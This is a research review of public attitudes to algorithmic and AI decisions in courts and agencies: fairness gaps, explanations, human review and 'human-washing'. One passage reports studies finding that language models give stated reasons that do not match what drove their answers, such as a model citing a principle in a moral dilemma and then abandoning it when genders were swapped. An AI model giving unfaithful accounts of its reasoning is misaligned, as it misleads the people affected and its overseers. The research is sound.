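Every rule generalises, and some people have circumstances that the rule-makers didn't foresee. Individual justice means assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Software that learns from past cases works by generalising, and Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly object that software relies too much on what it can count, so an agency that automates a decision ends up making a different decision. They don't think adding a human reviewer is an easy solution, because people often do badly when they check an algorithm's output.

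Huq answers that humans generalise too, and that a program can take in plenty of detail about an individual. He concedes that general evidence is sometimes the wrong kind, and borrows an example to show when. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, and a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both have good grounds, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red. A court that punishes people because most people like them are guilty is relying on evidence like the owner's. That evidence would have been the same whatever they had done, so the threat of punishment gives them no reason to obey the law.

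Huq thinks this doesn't affect most government software, because it makes predictions and doesn't assign blame for past acts. He asks why population-wide evidence is good enough for seatbelt laws and school vaccinations but not for bail. One answer is that everybody has to wear a seatbelt, whereas a bail decision singles out one person for jail. She might reasonably want the court to look at more than the record of people like her.

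Mercy is even harder to program. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that people can show mercy because they could be in the other person's place, that a humane legal system needs it, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. Huq replies that mercy is a poor foundation for a right, because an official may grant it but nobody is entitled to it. His point about rights is fair, but a state could keep a human in the process to make mercy possible without promising it to anyone.

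Discretion can also harm other people. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which work much like a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Judges' sentences for similar cases then varied more, and in some places the differences between judges almost doubled. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Huq reads this as a warning to anyone who wants to add human judgment to a formula.

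*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a middle course between letting officials depart from a rule whenever they like and never letting them. It proposes testing a data-driven rule by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a wrong result would do. Under this approach, a program could decide on a small refund by itself, but a court would need to look much more closely before jailing somebody on an uncertain prediction.

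### The case for machine judges

For decisions that agencies and courts make in large numbers, such as those on benefits and bail, Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He excludes ethical judgments, questions about causation, and cases without enough past data to learn from, which rules out much of what courts do at trial.

For Huq, a calibrated tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and must satisfy the law on due process, privacy and equality. Statisticians use the term more narrowly, calling a tool calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 people it puts at 20 per cent risk go on to offend. Huq describes his proposal as tentative and leaves most of the detail to later work.

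Under such a right, Catherine Taylor could complain that the system was bad, but not merely that it had got her case wrong. Huq compares this with criminal trials, where the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, and so accepts that courts will sometimes convict an innocent person. But that person can appeal. A claimant would also struggle to show that a whole system is defective, as Civio's long fight for BOSCO's code suggests. The right would be most useful in a country with an independent body that tests the software and can order changes.

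Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, goes further and would let software decide contested questions of law. He thinks we should evaluate an AI judge by its output, however it works inside, and compare it with the average human in the job. He proposes a Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The computer and, say, ten average performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts marks the results without knowing who produced them. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. An AI candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appeal judges whom a president might otherwise choose.

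Volokh would test AI judges by having a panel grade their written opinions for persuasiveness. An AI that can write winning briefs can also write the best opinion for each side of a case and choose the more persuasive one. He argues that if the opinion persuades the panel members, they have concluded that the result is right. He would first have software draft opinions for human judges, then let it decide cases itself if judges kept adopting its drafts. He treats fact-finding separately, expects that the US Constitution would have to change, and sees hacking as one of the main practical dangers.

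This would give losing parties a full written answer to their case, which BOSCO's applicants never had. But the test works only to the extent that persuasive opinions are also correct. A skilled enough writer can make either result persuasive, and the panel may then be judging the prose rather than the decision. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts a kind of arms race, in which judges use AI to make their opinions more convincing and the public becomes more cynical to avoid being fooled. Volokh's panel can also miss a mistake in a persuasive opinion, just as the widow could miss one when given a true reason.

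### What a better machine could not supply

Better software would weaken the argument from mistakes the most, at least in decisions with a right answer that somebody can check. It could also meet much of Fuller's demand if it took in new facts and arguments and changed its results in response. A well-designed system could also help with unusual cases by detecting applications that look unlike anything in its training data and passing them to an official. A human would still decide those cases, which is close to what Binns wants.

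Brennan-Marquez and Henderson object to what the machine is, so no improvement in its performance can satisfy them. Better performance also cannot answer the argument from mercy if mercy depends on a judge who could need it herself. The argument from respect is less clear, because someone who takes Waldron to require only that the authority listen and respond might accept a good enough machine, while someone who thinks respect has to come from another person would not. As software gets more accurate, the case for human judges will therefore depend more and more on objections that lower error rates cannot answer. Experiments are needed to find out how many people share those objections.

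### Which reasons move people?

Testing whether people value a hearing only for its effect on the result requires offering one that can't affect it. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley did this in 1990 with 179 students who were about to do a task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set a target for the task, some gave it only afterwards, and some never gave it. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still rated it fairer than those who had no say. The students' sense of control explained part of the benefit of speaking but not all of it, so they seem to have valued a hearing both for its influence on the result and for its own sake.

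That result fits the New Jersey litigants who cared more about telling their side of the story than about winning. But the students had little at stake in the experiment's target. They were also heard by a human, so Lind and his colleagues could not show whether speaking to a machine too late to change the decision would have the same effect.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, put the question to 1,919 American job seekers. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature counts. Each person made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems differed in who decided, in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and in four safeguards. The following changes made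 people more likely to choose a system:

| Change | Rise in the chance of choosing the system (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| 10 instead of 30 per cent wrongful rejections | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
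| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

People valued having a human in charge about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. If they wanted a human only to catch mistakes, they should value one more when there are more mistakes to catch. An appeal could rescue up to three times as many qualified applicants from a system that wrongly rejects 30 per cent as from one that wrongly rejects 10 per cent. Yet people valued an appeal about the same in both cases, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than three percentage points. The value of a human decision-maker also showed no sign of rising with the error rate. It was 28.5 points at the lowest rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest.

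People also preferred a human who decided after seeing the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. This preference, about 3 points, did not grow with the error rate either, even though only the first human can accept somebody the AI would have rejected. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants seem to value procedure partly for its own sake.

The evidence for that motive is indirect. Participants earned an average of 84 pence at a rate of about £10.22 an hour, so they spent about five minutes on all eight comparisons and the other questions. People choosing that quickly may just count good features without thinking about how an appeal and an error rate work together. A lower error rate did change their choices a great deal, but it takes more thought to see that the error rate should also change the value of an appeal. Wang and colleagues mention other possibilities,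 such as applicants doubting that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes. They also told participants that appeals were free but didn't say how well they worked.

The findings probably apply best to benefits and visas, where a wrongly refused claimant is in much the same position as a wrongly rejected job applicant. They apply less well to bail, where a court can also make the opposite mistake and release somebody dangerous, and to sentencing, where people may disagree about what counts as a mistake. A job seeker can also apply elsewhere, as Wang and colleagues point out, while a defendant has only one court. That difference might make people in legal cases care more about accuracy, procedure or both, but this experiment cannot show which.

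In Germany, information about accuracy made much less difference. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, surveyed 2,661 people about an algorithm that predicts burglaries for the police or one that predicts skin cancer. Some were randomly shown a version that caught about 10 per cent of cases, and others a version that caught about 90 per cent. With the higher rate, average support on a scale from 0 to 1 rose only from 0.60 to 0.63 for the police algorithm and from 0.64 to 0.66 for the cancer algorithm.

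Other attitudes went with much larger differences in support. Holding other things equal, people with the most trust in the institutions involved scored 0.11 to 0.17 higher than those with the least. The gap between those who cared most and least about security or health was 0.17 to 0.19. Unease about technology went with the largest differences, with support about 0.6 lower for the police algorithm and 0.4 to 0.45 lower for the cancer one. These are correlations, since the researchers could randomly assign only accuracy, so building trust would not necessarily raise support by the same amount.

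A hit rate is also a poor measure of accuracy by itself. An algorithm that predicted a burglary in every street would have a perfect hit rate, and respondents did not learn how often the algorithms raised false alarms. Nobody asked them to think about the figures, and many spent little time on the introduction. The survey measured support for using an algorithm, so it gives no direct evidence about appeals or human judges. It does suggest that people struggle to use an accuracy figure without something to compare it with. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study saw two error rates side by side and cared about the difference.

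People can evidently care about accuracy, as they seemed to in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and still pay little attention to an accuracy figure. A claimant with a single refusal letter is more like the German respondents than the job seekers, because she sees only one system and has nothing to compare it with. If an agency wanted the software's accuracy to influence her, it would have to tell her how often its officials were wrong before the software was introduced, and many agencies may never have measured that.

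## Do explanations make machine decisions acceptable?

An agency can rarely tell a refused applicant how often its software gets such decisions wrong, but it can usually give her a reason for the refusal. In surveys, a reason specific to the applicant's case makes the decision seem much fairer and closes about two-thirds of the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. But a reason with no content also raises fairness ratings, so people may accept explanations that don't help them.

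### One refusal, five letters

A German mother wants a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of home for her three-year-old daughter. She applies to three public centres, and the local government turns her down. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, wrote five versions of her refusal letter:

- With no explanation, the letter contains only the refusal.
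- An empty explanation adds that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations".
- An abstract rule sets out the criteria. Allocation depends on how much room the chosen centres have, so that children get care near home from the date their parents want.
- A causal explanation gives the rule and then the reason for this refusal, which is that none of the centres she named has a free place.
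- A counterfactual explanation gives the rule and then a change that could have altered the result. If she had considered bilingual centres further from home, she could have had an offer.

Only the causal and counterfactual letters give individualised reasons.

Henning and Langenbach ran their experiment with 4,250 people, using quotas to match the German population on age, gender and education. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published a version of the paper in 2026. Each participant read decisions on the daycare application, an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, and a graduate's application for a master's course in psychology. For each participant, all three decisions had the same kind of explanation and decision-maker. Human decisions carried an official's signature, and an opening sentence identified those that were fully automated.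 Participants rated the fairness of each decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

This is how much each explanation raised the rating, compared with no explanation, and the fairness gap that remained:

| Explanation | Rise for a human decision | Rise for an automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
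| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Without an explanation, the automated decision scored 0.577 lower than the human one. Causal reasons raised both scores, but they raised the automated decision's score by 0.391 more, so the gap fell to about 0.19. Counterfactual reasons cut the original gap by 0.365, to about 0.21. The empty explanation seems to have widened the gap slightly, but that could easily be chance.

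An automated decision with causal reasons scored about 0.64 higher than a human decision with none. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each safeguard helped the human at least as much as the algorithm, so the human stayed ahead. In the German experiment, reasons helped the machine more, so an agency could narrow the gap by giving them even if its officials wrote equally good letters. Perhaps readers assume that an official looked at the file, whatever the letter contains, but need evidence that a program did.

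The gap narrowed by different amounts across the three applications. For the master's course, it was only 0.06 with causal reasons. For the asylum seeker, it was 0.18, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance, but with only about 400 people in each group they could easily have missed a real gap of that size. For the daycare place, it fell from 0.63 to 0.26 with causal reasons and to 0.36 with counterfactual ones. The mother's causal letter scored about 0.4 higher than her counterfactual one, although the two types of letter scored equally well on average across the three applications. Some readers may have felt that the counterfactual letter blamed her for wanting a centre near home.

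More information was not always better. When a human decided on the master's application, individualised reasons scored no higher than the empty explanation, and the abstract rule scored lower. The rule for the master's course was much longer than the other two rules. Henning and Langenbach suspect its length put people off, but they can't show this.

A full daycare centre is also an easy reason to accept. All three decisions had clear causes, and Henning and Langenbach say it is still an open question how well reasons work when decisions involve discretion or a program relies on correlations. Suppose the mother had learned that the program gave her a low priority because families in her postcode tend to move away. That reason would be specific and true, but it might make the refusal seem less fair.

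### Why an empty reason works

Every public authority has to follow the applicable regulations, so the mother learns nothing from a letter that mentions them. This empty explanation still had nearly half as much effect as the causal one for human decisions, and about a quarter as much for automated ones.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces the idea of placebo information to research by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept a less informative excuse when the inconvenience is small. They proposed that people think carefully about an explanation only when something prompts them to. People notice when an explanation is missing, but an empty one may satisfy them.

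Unlike a survey participant, a real mother has a good reason to read the letter closely, so the survey may exaggerate how well an empty sentence would work on her. People who depend on an agency can also be harder to persuade than the general public. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, benefit recipients largely reject AI in welfare decisions, and offering them a right to appeal raised their trust only slightly.

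People may also value the effort behind an explanation. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, on a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give the public recommendations. Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to follow it when it came with any kind of explanation. The paper suggests that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself. An agency can appear to make that effort without telling people anything useful.

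Explaining a decision probably reassures people more than publishing the algorithm behind it. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested both on Dutch citizens, using a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations raised trust more than access to the algorithm did, and to some extent they also raised trust in the human official, though results differed between the two cases. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and again found that explanations raised trust, but in their data access to the algorithm mattered too, according to the study's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. If the original result is right, releasing BOSCO's source code will do little to change how the average applicant feels about the program.

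An explanation also does not replace a chance to object. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people an invented process for approving holiday or home loans. The process came with or without an explanation, a right to contest the decision, and human oversight. Explanations raised ratings of how well the process informed applicants, and a right to contest raised ratings of the procedure itself. Human oversight had no detectable effect. People who gave higher ratings of either kind also tended to rate the process as fairer overall. Even when applicants could appeal, people tended to give low ratings to applicants' voice and influence over the result.

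### Using a reason to object

Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which explaining the outcome made people feel better informed but also led them to question how the procedure worked. A good explanation ought to make people less willing to accept a wrong decision, though an agency that wants its decisions accepted might see their questions as a failure.

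Suppose one of the three daycare centres has a free place because a family moved away last week, but the program used an old list. The mother can't discover this from the empty letter. She learns from the abstract rule that free places matter, but not that the program found none. With the causal letter, she can phone the three centres and ask. With the counterfactual letter, she will probably apply to a centre further away and may get a place there without ever finding out about the mistake.

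Henning and Langenbach's participants gave the causal and counterfactual letters similar ratings on average, so the ratings are weak evidence about which letter would help an applicant catch a mistake. The researchers did not vary whether the refusal was correct. A study could vary this by giving participants the same kinds of explanation for right and wrong decisions and measuring which kind helps them tell the two apart.

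*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations as the standard way in machine learning to help people understand a decision and get a better one in future, and examines how far they also help people contest the decision they already have. A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, so somebody has to choose which one the applicant gets. A mother who was refused a place for her daughter might have got one if she had applied to a centre across town, if her daughter had been a year older, or if ten other families had not applied. She could act only on the first. Henning and Langenbach also point out that an honest counterfactual may reveal that the program used a criterion the law forbids, which the applicant could use against the agency.

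Metikoš and Van Domselaar treat explanations mainly as a means of contesting a decision, but they recognise that explanations are hard for recipients to use this way. Most litigants and their lawyers are not computer scientists and cannot audit a system for bias or mistakes, a problem some scholars call the "transparency fallacy". This matters less for daycare, since anybody can ask whether a centre has room. A defendant with a high risk score is much worse off, because she might need an expert to find out whether the score was reasonable.

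An explanation can do harm if it leads people to accept a decision without helping them object to it. Metikoš and Van Domselaar give the example of a system that profiles litigants by ethnicity, accompanied by a plausible but inaccurate explanation suggesting that it is unbiased. The explanation could protect the system from scrutiny. Some critics call devotion to procedures for their own sake "procedural fetishism".

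### Whether the reason is the real one

The mother can check whether the centres are full, but not whether that is why the program refused her. To give her the real reason, the explanation has to be not just plausible but faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its result.

It is easy to explain a decision faithfully when software applies written rules, as BOSCO did. The program can record which tests it ran on an application, and the agency can print them in the letter. This is much harder for a system that has learned from past cases and combines a great many factors. A common method, LIME, slightly changes some of the entries in the application, records how the result changes, and fits a simple model to the pattern. The applicant then gets a list of the entries that matter most in the simple model. The list may be roughly right for her case, but it describes the simple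 model rather than the system itself. Metikoš and Van Domselaar note that such methods can produce several plausible explanations of the same system that contradict each other.

An agency could avoid the problem by using a system simple enough for people to follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends this for predicting reoffending, and argues that simple models can be as accurate there as opaque ones, though they may cost more to develop. But requiring simple systems might rule out large language models, because nobody can follow their very large networks.

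Language models readily give specific reasons when asked. INACIA, a Brazilian system that Metikoš and Van Domselaar describe, uses a language model to sort cases by their legal merits and give reasons for each classification. These reasons look like what the daycare mother needs, but researchers have found that language models' stated reasons do not always match what produced the answer.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates how researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that affected its judgment. A model is told that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and judges this to be generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly" and ask again. If the judgment changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, the explanation fails the test. Turpin and colleagues used a similar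 approach in 2023 and found that models often gave answers based on stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype, as *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises.

Newer evidence is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of nearly identical cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A second model saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without the tested model's explanation and then with it. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction.

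The explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 per cent of the wrong predictions, depending on which model wrote them. To take invented numbers, if the second model predicted 70 of 100 cases correctly without explanations and 79 with them, the explanations would have fixed 9 of its 30 mistakes, or 30 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

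But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five of the models making predictions got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, giving as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The most capable models gave fewer misleading explanations than the smallest ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Developers have since released much stronger models, but better answers do not necessarily come with more faithful explanations.

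Language models can also give reasons that are plainly false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models trivia questions with several possible answers, such as a list of films, and a short profile of each answer. The models chose one answer and then named something they said was missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. In a pilot, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile did contain the fact. A claimant could spot this kind of mistake, as a widow would if an agency refused her claim for lack of a death certificate she had sent.

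Rastogi then added the fact listed as missing in the model's explanation to the profile, to see whether the model's choice would change. In one set of tests, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In two others, it made no reliable difference. So a claimant who supplied the missing fact might still get the same decision, with a new reason. Human officials treated Bismillah Bee, who lost her poverty card in Telangana, in much the same way.

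Nobody has a fully satisfactory test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers must rely on indirect measures, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same question can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, and that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. An agency that tested its software without explanations would therefore not know how accurate the software is when it has to give them.

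### Do we ask more of machines than of judges?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold opaque software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A judge's mood or upbringing may affect a ruling, but the judgment won't mention it. The losing party disputes the stated reasons without asking how the judge's brain produced them. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should likewise give reasons that a person could act on or dispute, rather than describe their inner workings.

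Humans are often wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people looked at two photographed faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in three experiments that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports their explanation that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

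Machines may need more scrutiny than judges even if both are equally opaque. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that human opacity is less dangerous because humans think in similar and fairly stable ways. Courts and employers have long experience of human prejudice and know roughly what to look for. Software changes quickly, and different systems learn from different data, so a system may discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to check. This argument is more persuasive for systems that learn than for a program like BOSCO, which has fixed rules.

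Reasons like those a judge gives are also little help when a machine has a technical fault, as BOSCO did. Some philosophers argue that a malfunction calls for an explanation of the system's design, which nobody would need from a human official. Human officials, unlike programs, also have a right to privacy, which limits how far anyone may investigate their motives.

Another difference is that giving a reason tends to change how people behave afterwards. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, people kept choosing the face they had been tricked into defending. An official who refuses an application for lack of work experience and then accepts an identical one can expect complaints and perhaps an appeal, so she has some incentive to act consistently with her reasons, even if they were not the original basis for her decision. GPT-5.2, by contrast, gave a principle for letting the men die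 and abandoned it when the men and women were swapped.

Zerilli has since proposed a standard that deals with much of this. It requires that people be able to predict a machine's decisions from its stated reasons at least as well as they can predict an official's decisions from hers. Mayne and colleagues' method measures almost exactly that for machines, and researchers could also use it on benefit officers or visa officials. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) is similarly even-handed, but for a different reason, arguing that opaque decisions threaten people's control over their own lives whether a human or a machine makes them.

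Holding humans and machines to the same standard would also require more of many human officials. Henning and Langenbach found that individualised reasons made human decisions seem considerably fairer, so agencies have grounds to improve the letters explaining those decisions. The two researchers also note that some legal systems require human officials to give reasons but exempt automated decisions, which is the opposite of what Zerilli and colleagues fear.

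There is still a practical reason to expect more of machines than of judges. An agency can rerun the mother's application through its software with one fact changed and see whether the result changes as the letter implied. Nobody can do this with a judge, because the judge will remember the first case.

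## How much human review does it take to satisfy people?

Individualised reasons narrowed the fairness gap in Henning and Langenbach's experiment but did not close it. An agency could try to close the rest by adding human review, but the software saves no work if an official redoes the whole job, so it matters how little review people will accept. In experiments about courts, a brief review seems to be enough. A judge who has the final say but reviews the case only briefly gets about the same fairness ratings as one who works without software. In experiments about loans and permits, human involvement made little difference, and people cared more about the chance to appeal.

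### A judge who takes a brief look

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. Three of the five researchers had measured the original fairness gap in 2020 and 2021, and the new experiments again used a criminal sentence, a bail decision and an arbitration. Participants read about an algorithm deciding alone, a human deciding alone, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. In a talk with the same title, Hermstrüwer (2026) explained that the judge's review was also either thorough or brief, with or without an algorithm. People might rate a hurried judge lower whatever tools she used, and this design separates that reaction from any objection to the algorithm.

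Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. Giving a human the final say removed the gap, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal.

The strength of that finding depends on how small a gap the experiments could detect. If the researchers divided people evenly among the five kinds of court, about 1,500 people read about each kind. If their ratings varied as much as in similar studies, groups of that size would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Any remaining gap is therefore probably much smaller than the drop of about half a point when an algorithm decides alone.

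Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Their 264 participants assessed a legal decision after reading that it came from a human, an AI or both. The AI scored lower on procedure and on interactional fairness (how the decision-maker treats the people involved), while the hybrid scored about the same as the human. This is weak evidence that the hybrid and the human are equal, because with fewer than 90 people per group, assuming equal groups, the experiment could easily have missed a half-point difference.

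A human judge did not reassure everybody. In the published results, the hybrid court closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer reported in March 2026 that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than white participants did. In an earlier talk on *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Langenbach (2025) described the first 4,800 or so observations, in which the gap persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among white ones. These findings are compatible if many Black participants expect less of a judge, and so see less difference between a judge and an algorithm and are less reassured by the judge's return. But the group that stood out had narrowed from Black participants to Black liberals by publication, and chance produces patterns more easily in small groups.

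### Human-washing

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this result invites "human-washing". An agency with a flawed algorithm can add a human who barely looks at the cases, and people may then accept the process as legitimate even though the flaw remains.

Suppose the Spanish ministry had had officials spend a few seconds approving each of BOSCO's refusals. An official would have seen that a widow's income was above the limit and approved the refusal, without noticing that BOSCO had never checked whether she qualified as a widow. If Spaniards reacted as the participants did, they would rate this process about as fair as one in which officials decided every claim themselves. Human-washing may be even easier outside the experiments, because participants read that the review was brief, whereas few real claimants find out how long anybody spent on their file.

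People can accept a brief review without being gullible. Each participant judged only one arrangement, so those who saw a brief review had no thorough one to compare it with. An experienced judge may not need long for a simple bail case. People may also care that a particular person has taken responsibility for the decision, however long the review took. Fairness ratings don't measure whether a reviewer improves the decisions.

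### Degrees of control

In an earlier experiment, people did notice how much the human contributed. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked about three public decisions in which the decision-maker had to make a prediction: where to deploy police, based on the risk of violent crime in each area; which applicants a school should admit, based on their chance of graduating; and where to settle refugees, based on their chance of finding work in a particular place.

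Each participant read all three stories with the same procedure, which was one of four:

- With a human alone, an official analyses the material and decides.
- With high involvement, the official sees the computer's analysis but always makes her own as well before deciding.
- With low involvement, the decision usually rests on the computer's analysis. The official makes her own only in some cases, though she keeps the final say.
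- With a machine alone, the computer decides and nobody can override it.

These are the average fairness ratings from 1 to 7:

| | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

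Across the three decisions, the machine scored 0.25 lower than the human alone. Low involvement, where an official usually did no analysis of her own, closed 0.20 of that gap. But this varied a good deal between settings. In school admissions, low involvement closed only about a third of the gap and scored clearly below the admissions board deciding alone. In policing there was no gap to close, because people rated a police officer no higher than a computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this reflects falling trust in the police after abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

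High involvement scored 0.36 higher than low involvement, whereas participants in the court experiments hardly distinguished a thorough review from a brief one. This may be because the judge in the court stories reviewed the case at least briefly, while the official with low involvement often relied entirely on the computer. People may care more about whether a human looks at each case than about how long the review takes. They may also assume that judges are more careful than other officials.

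People also expected high human involvement to produce the most accurate predictions, which partly explains why they thought it fairest. They rated the machine as less fair than the human even though they expected it to be about as accurate (4.83 against 4.90 on a seven-point scale), so expected accuracy does not explain that gap. But in Chen and colleagues' 2021 bail experiment, expected accuracy accounted for nearly a third of the fairness gap. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's result is the better guide for public agencies, proving the software accurate would do little to make full automation acceptable.

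High involvement also saves no labour, because the official does the same analysis as before and must also read the computer's. An agency that buys software to cut costs will tend to prefer low involvement, which people in two of the three settings rated about as fair as a human alone, or fairer.

Which part of the work the software does may also matter. A 2021 online survey in Lithuania divided judging into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, for example by writing the judgment. The 269 respondents said how much automation at each stage would best ensure a fair verdict. For gathering information, 40 per cent chose the middle of five levels. At each later stage only 17 to 21 per cent did, and the most common choice was a low level. Lawyers wanted less automation than other people in carrying out the decision. The respondents were volunteers, many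 recruited through legal news sites and Facebook groups, so they don't represent the country. But each person answered for all four stages, so the comparison between stages is more reliable than the percentages.

The survey is hard to reconcile with the high ratings for hybrid courts, where the algorithm even recommends a decision. People may accept a larger role for software in an existing arrangement than they would give it when dividing the work themselves.

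### Loans and permits

Some researchers, including Yurrita and colleagues in their loan experiment, found that adding a human did little or nothing. In that experiment's scenario, an algorithm assessed every application, and a bank employee stepped in only when the algorithm had low confidence in its prediction. Most refusals would presumably never reach the employee.

Yurrita and colleagues calculated that their data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. But they designed the experiment to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. The whole gap between human and algorithm in the 2021 bail experiment was only about a third of a standard deviation, so they could have missed an effect of that size.

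Participants' written comments suggest that they did care about human involvement. Seventy-five of the 267 asked for more of it, including people whose version already had oversight. But 47 liked the speed of an automated process, and 39 thought it removed human prejudice. People who read about oversight also rated the process as slightly less consistent and more open to bias. Human involvement may have raised fairness ratings in some respects and lowered them in others, leaving the average unchanged.

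Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used a much larger sample. In December 2019 they ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK, who chose between pairs of systems for handling work visas and residents' parking permits. For parking, some people read that officials had little discretion, because permits depended on location. Others read that officials had a lot, because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in the chance that people chose a system with each feature:

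| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 instead of 80 per cent of the algorithm's decisions correct | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Appeal possible | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Details of the algorithm available | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Official makes 75 per cent of the decision instead of none | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The four-point visa effect is the only effect of human involvement that is statistically significant by the usual standard. Horvath and colleagues also report that people preferred to cap the official's share at 25 per cent when she had a lot of discretion, but that result is not significant. When people rated how fair each system was, human involvement mattered even less, while accuracy and appeals still had clear effects. A larger human role did little to make people more forgiving of an inaccurate or secretive system.

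### Why the results differ

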